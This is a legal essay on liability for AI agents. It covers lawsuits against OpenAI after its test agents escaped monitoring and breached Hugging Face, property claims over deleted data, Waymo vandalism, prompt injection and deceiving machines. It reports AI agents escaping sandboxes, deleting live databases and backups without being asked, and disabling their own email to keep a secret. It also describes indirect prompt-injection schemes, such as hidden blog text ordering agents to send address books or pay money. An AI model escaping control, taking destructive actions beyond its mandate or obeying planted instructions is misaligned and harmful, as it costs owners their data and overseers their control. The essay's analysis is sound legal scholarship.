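Businesses benefit much less, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for professional purposes, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if the attack had happened in Paris a year later, because Hugging Face is a company and the agents mostly copied its data. OpenAI was also testing an experimental model internally, which is probably not placing it on the market, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as having been "released".

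### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI doesn't deny that its agents got into Hugging Face. The parties dispute what the company knew beforehand, how it ran its tests and what it told the public. The state has not yet proved its allegations on any of these points.

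California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew were dangerous. He says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and he blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring.

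According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If the state can prove these figures, they would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected another incident, though much depends on how many of the losses of control happened before July and how serious they were. An agent opening a forbidden web page, for example, would give OpenAI little reason to expect an attack on another company.

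The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. It doesn't ask for damages for negligence. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

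The nuisance claim is a stretch but not hopeless. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law in a comparable way to opioid marketing. The lead paint was already in a great many homes, whereas OpenAI can argue that the attack had one main victim and that the danger to everyone else is speculative. Bonta responds that the danger comes from how OpenAI tests its models, and that other targets included websites, code databases and a foreign government's health data.

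He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, abate the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and give up any resulting profits. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would cost the two defendants $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each of the 17,000 recorded actions against Hugging Face counted, the total would be $85 million. The court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

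OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It pointed to the reports it had published, the organisations it had notified and the safeguards it had strengthened, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. These steps may persuade a judge that a broad injunction is unnecessary. OpenAI's argument about other labs is weaker, because a whole industry can be careless, as *The T.J. Hooper* shows. If every lab had identified the problem before July, the attack was also easier to foresee.

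### The private suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, had sued OpenAI in the same court on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law by knowingly and without permission accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to access them. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that employees or officers did so with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". LASST also argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to leave others to bear the cost of its unsafe decisions.

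LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But the computer crime law requires knowledge, and AB 316 doesn't establish it. OpenAI can say that nobody at the company knew about the break-in without blaming the agents' autonomy. The unfairness claim looks stronger, because LASST could prove it without showing that anyone knew about the break-in.

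LASST must also show that it suffered a loss of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public. That might be enough, because the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending isn't preparation for the lawsuit.

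LASST asks for injunctions and legal fees, not damages. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers through its agents. If OpenAI is right that it didn't know about the attack while it was happening, that injunction wouldn't have prevented it. LASST also wants a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. That ban could cover careless testing, but a judge may find it too vague to enforce.

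OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was taking no action.

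## When does harm to data or a computer count as property damage?

Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI itself, but the agents mostly copied data, and a court might find that copying damaged nothing Hugging Face owned. The same problem arises with much of the harm AI agents do, because it falls on data, accounts and servers. If a careless driver crushes a filing cabinet full of records, the owner has an ordinary claim for property damage, but if a careless company's AI agent wipes the same records from a rented server, their owner may have suffered only a financial loss, which is often not recoverable in negligence.

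### Two torts for movable things

Lawyers call movable property, such as a horse, a car or a computer, a chattel. In US law, someone commits conversion if he intentionally interferes with another person's chattel so seriously that he should pay its full value, as a thief does when he sells a stolen car. Someone who only takes the car for an afternoon and scratches it commits trespass to chattels, and pays for the scratch and the lost use.

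Trespass to chattels requires intentional interference that causes some injury. If a stranger sits in a parked car and leaves it as he found it, the owner can make him get out but can't recover damages. The law is stricter about land, where walking across a field is a trespass even if it does no harm.

### How much interference is enough?

In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), a federal court in Ohio accepted a claim of trespass to chattels over junk email. An advertiser had sent so much of it through CompuServe, an internet provider, that it used up disk space and processing power, and some customers cancelled.

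In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge, a site that compared auctions, sent eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day, between 1 and 2 percent of the requests eBay received. The federal court in California granted an injunction because other sites might copy Bidder's Edge and together slow eBay down. It did not think the unwanted visits were enough by themselves. In the same year, another judge rejected a similar claim by Ticketmaster because the load was very small and there was no sign of dozens of imitators.

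The Supreme Court of California then settled the rule for that state in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), by four votes to three. Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees over 21 months. When Intel tried to block him, he switched to other computers. The majority held that he had not committed trespass to chattels, because he had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. His emails used a little of the computers' capacity, but that was not trespass without a measurable loss.

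Intel's staff had spent time reading the emails and trying to block them, but the majority said that employees' time is not a chattel. It also thought that counting the effort to prevent an injury as the injury itself was circular. Trespass to chattels is therefore harder to prove than the loss element of the CFAA, for which the time engineers spend responding to an intrusion can be enough.

Suppose a music fan tells an AI agent to get two concert tickets. The agent sends the ticket site 500 requests a second, and the site goes down for three hours when it would have earned $4,000 an hour. The owner can prove injury because it lost the use of its computers and can put the loss at $12,000. If the agent instead opens one page a minute and copies the prices, the owner can't prove any injury.

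Under this tort, it doesn't matter whether the data an agent copies is secret. The California Court of Appeal (2022) rejected a claim against insurers and investigators who had allegedly copied two people's litigation files from someone else's computer system. The law firm Severson explains that the claim failed because the copying had not corrupted the files and the two people could still use them. On this reasoning, Hugging Face has no trespass claim for its copied datasets. It has a stronger claim for the server the agents took over, if it lost the use of that server or had to repair what they changed.

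Amazon would face the same difficulty if it sued Perplexity for trespass, a claim that Wilson Sonsini considers still open, because a shopper's AI agent may load no more pages than she would have herself. Amazon could argue, as eBay did, that millions of agents would slow its site, but that argument is weak if the agents mostly replace visits by humans. It also suits an injunction better than damages, because if a hundred companies' agents each take 1 percent of a site's capacity and it crashes, each company can say that its own agent made no difference.

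The law professor Richard Epstein urged the court in *Hamidi* to protect servers as it protects land, so that any unwanted contact would be a trespass. He expected website owners to allow most visits and negotiate licences for the rest. Mark Lemley, another law professor, objected that hundreds of millions of internet users would need permission in advance. Lemley's objection is weaker for AI agents, which could request permission automatically. But Epstein's rule would let a dominant shop keep out every agent that compares its prices with a rival's, and the shop would have little reason to negotiate.

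### Who intends the interference?

The intent these torts require is easier to prove than a guilty mind under the CFAA. The defendant must mean to affect the thing, or be substantially certain that he will, but he need not mean any harm or know that it belongs to someone else. In *Ranson v. Kitner* (1889), Illinois hunters who shot a dog they honestly mistook for a wolf had to pay for it because they had meant to shoot that animal.

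If the hunters had fired at a real wolf and the bullet had ricocheted off a rock and hit a dog they hadn't seen, they would not have intended to shoot the dog. When an AI agent picks its own target, the harm is often more like the ricochet. The builder with the unpaid invoices did not choose the server his agent broke into, and OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target. Both may have been negligent, but negligence is not enough for an intentional tort.

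A company that tells its agent to collect prices from every shop it can find is more like the hunters who shot the dog. The company may not know which shops the agent will visit, but it is certain that the agent will visit some, and it wants it to. A mistaken belief that the shops don't mind is no defence.

The music fan is a harder case. She meant her agent to use that ticket site, but she expected ordinary visits, which the site invites. The agent's provider may be the better defendant if it had seen its agents overload websites and still set no limit on retries. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gave providers some warning. Twenty researchers interacted with AI agents for two weeks and tried to make them fail. Some agents used computing resources without limit or made a service unavailable, and one disabled its own email program to try to protect a secret. Knowing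 that this can happen is not the same as being substantially certain that it will, so a claimant would usually do better to plead negligence.

### Losing money without losing property

A claimant in negligence usually has to prove injury or damage to property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a factory in Birmingham while it was melting steel. The English Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. The factory also lost £1,767 in profit because the power cut stopped it from processing four more batches. The court awarded nothing for this loss because it was not caused by damage to the factory's property.

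Courts draw this line partly because financial losses spread so far. A cut cable can stop work at a hundred factories, and their customers can lose money too. California's highest court applied a similar rule after a 2015 gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. It held that local businesses could not recover in negligence for the customers they lost.

Suppose the developer of a coding agent carelessly lets it wipe the database of a firm that provides booking software. The firm spends $20,000 rebuilding the records and loses $50,000 in subscriptions. The car rental companies that use the software lose $200,000 in bookings. If a court treats the wiped data as the firm's damaged property, the firm can claim $70,000, but the rental companies can probably claim nothing. If the court treats all the losses as purely financial, the firm may get nothing either.

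American judges have disagreed about whether lost data is physical damage, mostly in insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that it was, after a power cut wiped the programming from a company's computers. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that it was not, comparing lost data to a forgotten combination, which makes a lock useless without damaging it. The comparison is weak because a locksmith can open the lock, but often nobody can recover the data. Both cases depended on the wording of the policies, so a judge in a negligence case could decide either way. The new EU directive expressly covers destroyed data, but only for consumers.

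### Can anyone possess a file?

Some courts let people sue for conversion of data. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), an insurer took back a computer system it had leased to one of its agents and kept the customer records and personal emails he had stored on it. New York's highest court held that he could sue for conversion of the data. A New Zealand judge held in *Henderson v Walker* (2019) that conversion covers digital files, because it would be arbitrary to protect a record on paper but not on a disk.

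English law is narrower. A garage may keep a car until the customer pays for the repairs. In *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd* (2014), a company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database tried to keep the database until the publisher paid its bills, but the Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the judges thought that a person can control electronic information but cannot possess it.

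English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things a person can physically possess and rights they can enforce in court, such as a debt. The one operative section of the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* provides that a thing, including a digital one, can be property even if it is neither. The Act leaves courts to decide which things qualify and what remedies their owners have. During the debates, Parliament heard that the bill did not make every digital asset property, according to Parallel Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill [HL]*.

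The Act will probably help someone whose agent loses cryptocurrency more than someone whose agent deletes a database. Out-Law's *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions* reports the Commission's view that digital files and records will mostly fall outside the new category. One reason is that they are not "rivalrous", meaning that one person can use a file without preventing others from using it. This is a good reason not to treat copying as theft, but it doesn't fit the deletion of an only copy, which deprives the owner of the file as completely as burning a paper ledger would.

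Even property in the new category isn't protected as fully as a chattel. In *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* (2026), a husband claimed that his estranged wife had secretly recorded him to get the recovery phrase for his bitcoin. Somebody had moved 2,323 bitcoin, worth at least £160 million. Mr Justice Cotter struck out the claim for conversion because he was bound by *OBG v Allan* (2007). In that case the House of Lords had confined conversion to tangible things, partly because the majority did not want to impose conversion's strict liability on people who interfere in good faith with someone's contracts.

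The husband could still ask for the bitcoin back on other grounds, including unjust enrichment. Those grounds work best when somebody has received the asset. The Law Commission has identified a gap in the law where someone destroys a digital token without permission, and an AI agent could easily cause such a loss. If a company's agent sends a customer's tokens to an address that nobody can open, nobody is enriched and nobody can return the tokens. The judge accepted that courts might develop a new tort for some cases of this kind, but said it would not be conversion.

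An English claimant can instead sue for harm to the machine that holds the data. *Clerk & Lindsell on Torts*, a leading textbook that Cotter quotes, suggests that altering or erasing data is a trespass to the disk because it physically changes the disk. On the textbook's view, even a bot that only reads a website meets the formal requirements of trespass, though there would be a defence where the bot's behaviour is generally accepted. That goes further than *Hamidi*, but it may not help a business that keeps its data in the cloud, because the disk belongs to the hosting company and trespass protects whoever possesses it.

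### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin restored the data, so any claim would have been mainly for wasted time.

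The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 did more harm and involved more companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane writes that the Cursor agent was doing a routine job in a test version of the system. It found an access token meant for managing web domains, but the token could also be used to delete data at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database. In nine seconds, the agent deleted the database and its backups, which Railway kept in the same place. The newest remaining backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

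When asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway later recovered the database (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The remaining harm was about 30 hours of disruption and the cost of dealing with it.

PocketOS's claims for conversion or trespass would probably fail. No one at Cursor or Anthropic intended the deletion. Under the tool view, the deletion was PocketOS's own act because PocketOS was the user. Railway only carried out a request that came with a valid token. Negligence and contract claims are more promising, though when the parties have a contract, a court may allow only contract claims for purely financial losses.

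PocketOS could tell a court that Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and that Railway's token was unrestricted and its system had no confirmation step. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes that customers who deleted data through its dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while deletions by software took effect at once. Railway has since given software deletions the same 48 hours. US courts generally don't allow a later repair as proof of negligence, but the older dashboard feature would show that the precaution was practicable. Railway could reply that it had warned in its documentation that deleting a volume deletes its backups.

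A contract may take away most of what PocketOS could win. Software companies commonly exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, and cap their other liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. If the booking firm in the earlier example paid $200 a month for its coding agent, that cap would reduce its $70,000 claim to $2,400.

Courts don't always enforce these limits. In 2025 California's highest court held that a company cannot use a contract to limit damages for wilful injury. That ruling would rarely help someone suing the developer of an AI agent, because the developer seldom intends the harm. Proving gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, is a more realistic way to overcome a limit. After a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in 2024, Delta Air Lines claimed about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said their contract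 limited its liability to a few million. In 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass.

In England, a company that uses its standard terms to limit liability for negligence has to show that the limit is reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software led a council to overestimate its population and set its local tax too low. The supplier's contract limited its liability to £100,000, but the courts refused to enforce the limit, partly because the supplier was insured for £50 million. A small firm that signed a large AI company's standard contract could make a similar argument. Consumers have a more direct right under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires a trader to repair or pay for damage that digital content it sold does to a consumer's device or other digital content, if reasonable care would have prevented the damage.

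Cursor's and Railway's terms would not bind the rental companies, which never agreed to them. But the rental companies lost bookings, not property of their own, so the bar on pure economic loss would probably defeat a negligence claim. They could sue PocketOS for failing to provide the service they had paid for. If PocketOS had capped its liability in the same way, the rental companies would bear most of the loss themselves.

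## What wrong is done when someone damages, hijacks or deceives an AI agent?

At PocketOS the AI agent did the damage, but people also smash robots, hijack AI agents with planted text, and lie to them. In those cases a court has to identify a person who lost something, usually the owner or the user.

### Burned cars and slashed tires

Robotaxis are a good test case for physical damage, because they drive themselves and people often attack them. Fortune (2025) reported that vandals damaged at least six Waymo robotaxis during protests in Los Angeles that June and set some of them on fire.

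In California, anyone who maliciously damages another person's property commits vandalism, and the possible sentence rises once the damage reaches $400. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) describes four such charges against Walker Reed Quinn. He allegedly put a traffic cone on one car's sensors, damaged another's tires and mirror, and stamped on a windshield until it caved in while a passenger was inside. None of the charges depends on the cars driving themselves. When the same office charged someone with slashing Waymo tires, the district attorney spoke of "the destruction of other people's property", according to KQED.

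Fire can bring much heavier penalties. Quartz reports that prosecutors charged a 14-year-old for allegedly throwing a firework into a Waymo in San Francisco in 2024. Ian Moses got five years in prison, the mandatory minimum, for setting fire to an ordinary Tesla and a dealership, according to *Mesa Man Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2026).

The owner can also sue. In 2024 Waymo asked a San Francisco judge for about $271,000 from two people, Dodds reports in *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis*. One had allegedly damaged the tires of 19 cars, and Waymo wanted about $22,000 in compensation and another $66,000 in punitive damages. The other had allegedly rammed a Waymo with his Tesla and then posted that "this Waymo just rekt me". Waymo called the post defamatory, a claim that concerned the company's reputation because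 the car has none of its own.

Some attacks cause no visible damage. A man in Denver has thrown eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times since September 2026, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. A spokesman for the prosecutors thought this was probably not a crime because there was no damage. Waymo replied that it had to clean the cars and take them out of service. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports a total cost of roughly $2,000 and adds that prosecutors are still collecting evidence of damage.

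An English court might well disagree with the Denver spokesman. In *Hardman v Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset* (1986), protesters drew on a pavement in paint that rain would eventually have washed off. The court still found criminal damage because the council had paid to have the paint removed. Waymo could also bring a civil claim for trespass to chattels, because it lost the use of its cars.

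### What is a wiped agent worth?

Deleting a machine's software usually leaves the hardware intact. In *Cox v Riley* (1986), an English worker erased the programs from a circuit card that controlled a power saw, and the court treated this as criminal damage to the card. Since Parliament changed the rule in 1990, altering a computer's contents has been criminal damage only if it impairs the computer's physical condition. Prosecutors use section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act for other alterations. In the United States, deliberate deletion by an outsider fits the definition of damage in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

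The owner's loss is harder to measure. Shapira and colleagues ran their test agents on OpenClaw, which keeps an agent's persona, operating instructions, notes about its user and long-term memory in text files. The model is separate from these files, and several of the agents shared the same model. Someone who deletes an agent's files can therefore destroy most of what made it useful to its owner, even though the model still works for everyone else.

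Suppose a wedding planner has used an agent for two years. Its files hold what she has learned about 300 suppliers, her clients' wishes, and the instructions she has refined by trial and error. A former business partner logs in and deletes everything. The provider can start a new agent within a minute for $30 a month.

Courts usually measure damage to a thing by its fall in market value or by the cost of repair. Market value would give her almost nothing, because a blank agent is cheap and hardly anyone would pay for her notes. The cost of repair is fairer. If she needs 60 hours to rebuild the files and her time is worth $50 an hour, her loss is $3,000. If she also loses an $8,000 job because the new agent has no record of a booking, her loss rises to $11,000. The CFAA broadly follows this approach by counting the cost of restoring data and the revenue lost while a service is interrupted.

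With a backup from the night before, she might need only an hour. The deletion would still be unlawful, but she would have lost $50 and a day's notes, far below the $5,000 loss that most civil claims under the CFAA require. Similarly, a company that runs 100 identical agents loses a few minutes' work if someone deletes one, so a surviving copy mainly affects the amount of damages.

Tampering can do more harm than deletion. If the former partner changes only three suppliers' bank details, the planner may not notice for months, and once she does, she has to check every file. OpenClaw agents can also edit their own instructions, so she may struggle to tell the intruder's changes from the agent's.

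None of these measures compensates for emotional attachment to the agent. In *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013), an animal shelter had put down a family's dog by mistake. The Supreme Court of Texas refused to award damages for the dog's sentimental value, although Texas courts allow them for heirlooms that have no market value. A widower whose companion agent loses three years of conversations would therefore have a better argument if he compared its memory files to old letters rather than to a pet.

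### Orders hidden in a web page

In prompt injection, the attacker gets the agent to do the damage. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Prompt Injection Hacking* distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions into the AI tool, from indirect injection, in which the attacker hides them in a page, email or résumé that the tool reads later. Two of the firm's partners, Bush and Gray (2026), explain in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that a language model receives its operator's instructions and outside text in one stream. Nothing reliably makes the model treat the outside text as data rather than as instructions.

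Lawyers were considering a similar problem before these agents existed. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), by Calo, Evtimov and three colleagues, applies the CFAA to a series of imagined cases and finds it unclear whether such tricks count as hacking. Three of the five had already helped show that someone who knows how an image classifier works can make it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2018), they compare a founder who defaces a stop sign to mislead a driverless car with a shoplifter who wears makeup to fool a shop's facial recognition. Both have arguably transmitted information to trick a computer, but only the founder puts lives at risk, and wearing makeup is ordinarily legal.

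*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considers a customer who sends a model a misleading query, such as an X-ray altered so that the model calls it normal. The paper concludes that this is probably not unauthorized access, because the customer gets past no technical barrier. It is probably not "damage" either, because he hasn't deleted or corrupted anything and the model still works, even though it gave a wrong answer.

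That reasoning doesn't apply well to AI agents, because an agent can act on its mistake. A man might add a line to his own gardening blog that makes visiting agents send him their users' address books. He is entitled to write on his blog, and he never logs in to anyone's email.

Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not cover a blogger who hijacks a user's AI agent through a blog the agent reads. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court asked whether the gates to a part of a computer were up or down, meaning whether the person was allowed to access that part. The agent is allowed to read both the blog and the user's address book, and the blogger does not access the user's computer at all.

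Kilovaty's *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) argues that prompt injection can be unauthorized access. He compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form to get at restricted data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection illegal. But Kilovaty is writing about users who talk a chatbot into producing forbidden content, such as malicious code. He treats the chatbot's restrictions as the barrier to access, and admits that a court might see them as only a "speed bump". His comparison fits the gardening blog better in one respect, because the address book belongs to somebody else and the blogger has no permission to see it.

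*Amazon v. Perplexity* can support either side. Cooley describes the ruling as covering agents that act at a user's direction. If an agent is a tool of the person who directs it, the blogger used the agent to access the address book. Robert Morris likewise accessed computers through a program that spread without his help. But the judges also held that sending an agent instructions is not by itself access, and the blogger did even less than Perplexity. In a criminal case, the blogger could also rely on the rule of lenity.

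The blogger would be in more trouble if the planted line made agents delete their users' backups. The CFAA punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorization. Khanna doubts that ordinary language qualifies, but "information" seems broad enough to include it. The blogger could say that he transmitted nothing because the agents fetched the page, but that is a weak excuse when he wrote the line for them to fetch. Oddly, American hacking law probably covers the deleted backups but may not cover the stolen address books.

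The UK's Computer Misuse Act fits both cases better. Section 1 covers the stolen address books, because the blogger knowingly makes the victim's computer give him data he has no permission to see. It doesn't require him to get past a technical barrier. Deleting the backups would come under section 3. He might argue that people who send agents around the web consent to whatever the agents read. The High Court rejected a similar argument in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent a former employer millions of emails. The company consented to receiving ordinary emails, but not to emails sent to disrupt its system.

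The British statute may be too broad. A teacher might hide a line in an assignment that makes a chatbot mention bananas, to catch students who paste the assignment in. Running a program counts as access under the Act, so she has arguably accessed the student's chatbot without permission. A prosecutor would surely not charge her, but she would be relying on the prosecutor's good sense. Researchers who test agents face the same uncertainty. In the United States, the Justice Department has told its lawyers since May 2022 not to prosecute good-faith security research, as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes, but this policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

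The court decisions so far concern people who targeted courts. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* (2026), a man without a lawyer hid text in his filings telling any AI that read them to agree with him. Judge Walter Spader of the Connecticut Superior Court noticed strange white space on a printed copy and took away the man's right to file electronically. Bush and Gray say this is apparently the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. Earlier, in May, a Brazilian tribunal fined two lawyers 10 percent of the value of their claim for something similar.

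Both decisions rest on duties that people owe to a court, and the gardening blogger owes no such duties. Trade secret law may reach further. In *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in Massachusetts in 2025, one company accuses another of using prompt injection to extract secrets from its AI system. Bush and Gray think such deception would probably count as an improper way to obtain a secret. That would help the owner of a confidential system prompt, but not a user whose agent sends her money to a stranger. Fraud is the more natural claim for her.

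### Can anyone deceive a machine?

English law traditionally held that a machine could not be deceived. In 1903 Mr Justice Buckley defined deceiving as inducing "a man to believe that a thing is true which is false", and a machine has no beliefs. But taking goods from a machine could still be theft. In *R v Hands* (1887), the court found larceny where someone had put a brass disc into a machine and taken a cigarette.

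The High Court of Australia applied the same idea to a cash machine in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). A man had closed his bank account but kept the card. He withdrew $200 while the machine was offline and couldn't check the account. He argued that the bank had consented, because its machine gave him the money. The court held that a machine could not consent on the bank's behalf and upheld his conviction for larceny.

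Theft doesn't cover things like subscriptions, which can't be stolen the way a cigarette can. Parliament dealt with this in the Fraud Act 2006. Under section 2(5), a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". The offence is dishonestly making the representation to gain something or cause a loss, so nobody has to believe it. A seller who tells a shopping agent that a used laptop is new commits fraud even if the agent detects the lie.

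A planted instruction is a harder case, because "send $5,000 to this account" is not a statement of fact. Khanna mentions that security researchers have found instructions for a payment of that size on real web pages. A prosecutor would have to argue that the text falsely implies something, perhaps that it comes from the user. That argument seems right where the text imitates a message from the user, but it is weak for a bare command.

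Ordinary fraud in Germany requires a human being who is mistaken, so in 1986 legislators added a separate offence of computer fraud, section 263a of the Criminal Code. It covers anyone who, for unlawful gain, causes another person a financial loss by influencing the result of data processing, whether through false data, unauthorized use of data, or any other unauthorized influence on the process. A hidden command to an AI agent fits the last category even if it contains nothing false.

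German courts have narrowed part of the offence by comparing the machine to a person. To decide whether someone used data without authority at a cash machine, the Federal Court of Justice asks whether he would have deceived a bank clerk who checked only what the machine checks. This comparison would work badly for prompt injection. A human assistant who read a line on a gardening blog telling her to pay a stranger would ignore it. If a court required that the line would have deceived her too, the attacker would escape liability because his trick works only on software.

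US wire fraud law punishes a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences sent over a wire, even if the scheme fails. In 2021 a New York jury convicted Aleksandr Zhukov, whose programs imitated people viewing adverts. Businesses lost more than $7 million paying for the fake views, although software handled most of the transactions.

When someone is accused of deceiving a machine, it can be harder to identify a false statement than a victim. Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, an automated exchange, by driving up the price of a token and borrowing against it. A jury convicted him, but in May 2025 the trial judge acquitted him of wire fraud. The judge found too little evidence of a false statement, because the exchange had no rule against what he did and its program had measured the actual value of his account. In another New York case, prosecutors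 accused two brothers of luring other traders' bots into bad trades and taking about $25 million. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025.

An AI agent's user is in a better position than Mango Markets, because she has usually said what she wants. If an attacker plants an instruction that sends her money elsewhere, he can't easily say that he only used the system as he found it. But a wider definition of fraud could also catch researchers who trick systems to study them. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that these researchers also face the CFAA, copyright law and claims for breach of websites' terms.

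The victim of a lie can also sue for the tort of deceit, which normally requires that she relied on the lie. If only her agent read it, she may not have relied on it herself. In *Renault UK v Fleetpro* (2007), an English judge saw no objection in principle to holding that a fraudulent statement can be made to a machine acting for the claimant. The computer system at Renault's British company had processed orders that used a discount code for members of a pilots' union, although most of the buyers were not members. The judge's reasoning depended on the machine being set up to treat true and false information differently. An AI agent has no such fixed rule, but an expert could give it the true information many times and see whether it still buys the laptop.

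### An agent that nobody owns

In all these cases the claim belongs to a person, so nobody can claim on behalf of an agent that has no owner. Ownerless agents should be rare. If the owner dies, the agent's files and accounts pass to the heirs, and in England the property of a dissolved company goes to the Crown. But an owner can abandon an agent that keeps running on prepaid servers. Someone who then wipes it may owe the hosting company compensation for the intrusion, but people who used the agent for free advice would have no claim.

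Alexander and colleagues ask what will happen when people want to leave money to companion robots or emancipate them. At present, an owner who "freed" an agent by giving up all rights to it would remove its only legal protection.

The owner can also do whatever he likes to his own agent, as long as he breaks no contract. He can delete its memory or threaten it for fun without wronging anybody. The law doesn't let a dog's owner treat it like that, even though a dog is property too.

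### The comparison with cruelty to animals

For a long time, English law treated an injury to an animal mainly as a loss to its owner. A man who beat his own horse generally committed no offence until 1822, when Parliament made it a crime to treat horses, cattle and sheep cruelly. Under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, a person who causes a protected animal unnecessary suffering can go to prison for up to five years, even if he owns it. The animal still cannot claim damages. The state or a charity prosecutes, and a court can take the animal away from its owner.

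The comparison is attractive because similar protection for AI would not require legal personality. The best argument for such protection is that some AI systems might be able to suffer, now or later, and property law would give an owner no reason to care. The 2006 Act also provides for uncertain cases. It covers vertebrates, but ministers can extend it to other animals if they are satisfied, on scientific evidence, that those animals can feel pain or suffer.

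Kate Darling, a researcher on robots and society, argued in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012) that people who get used to abusing lifelike robots may become crueller to animals and other people, so the law could protect the robots even if they feel nothing. There is little evidence that abusing robots has this effect. If it does, the argument would apply equally to a convincing doll and would have little to do with whether the agent is intelligent.

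The main objection is that nobody knows how to test for suffering in software. A vet can compare a dog's nerves and behaviour with those of other mammals, but a language model has learned from human writing, so it can beg for mercy whether or not it feels anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. A developer could also train its agents to plead convincingly or never to complain, whichever suited its business.

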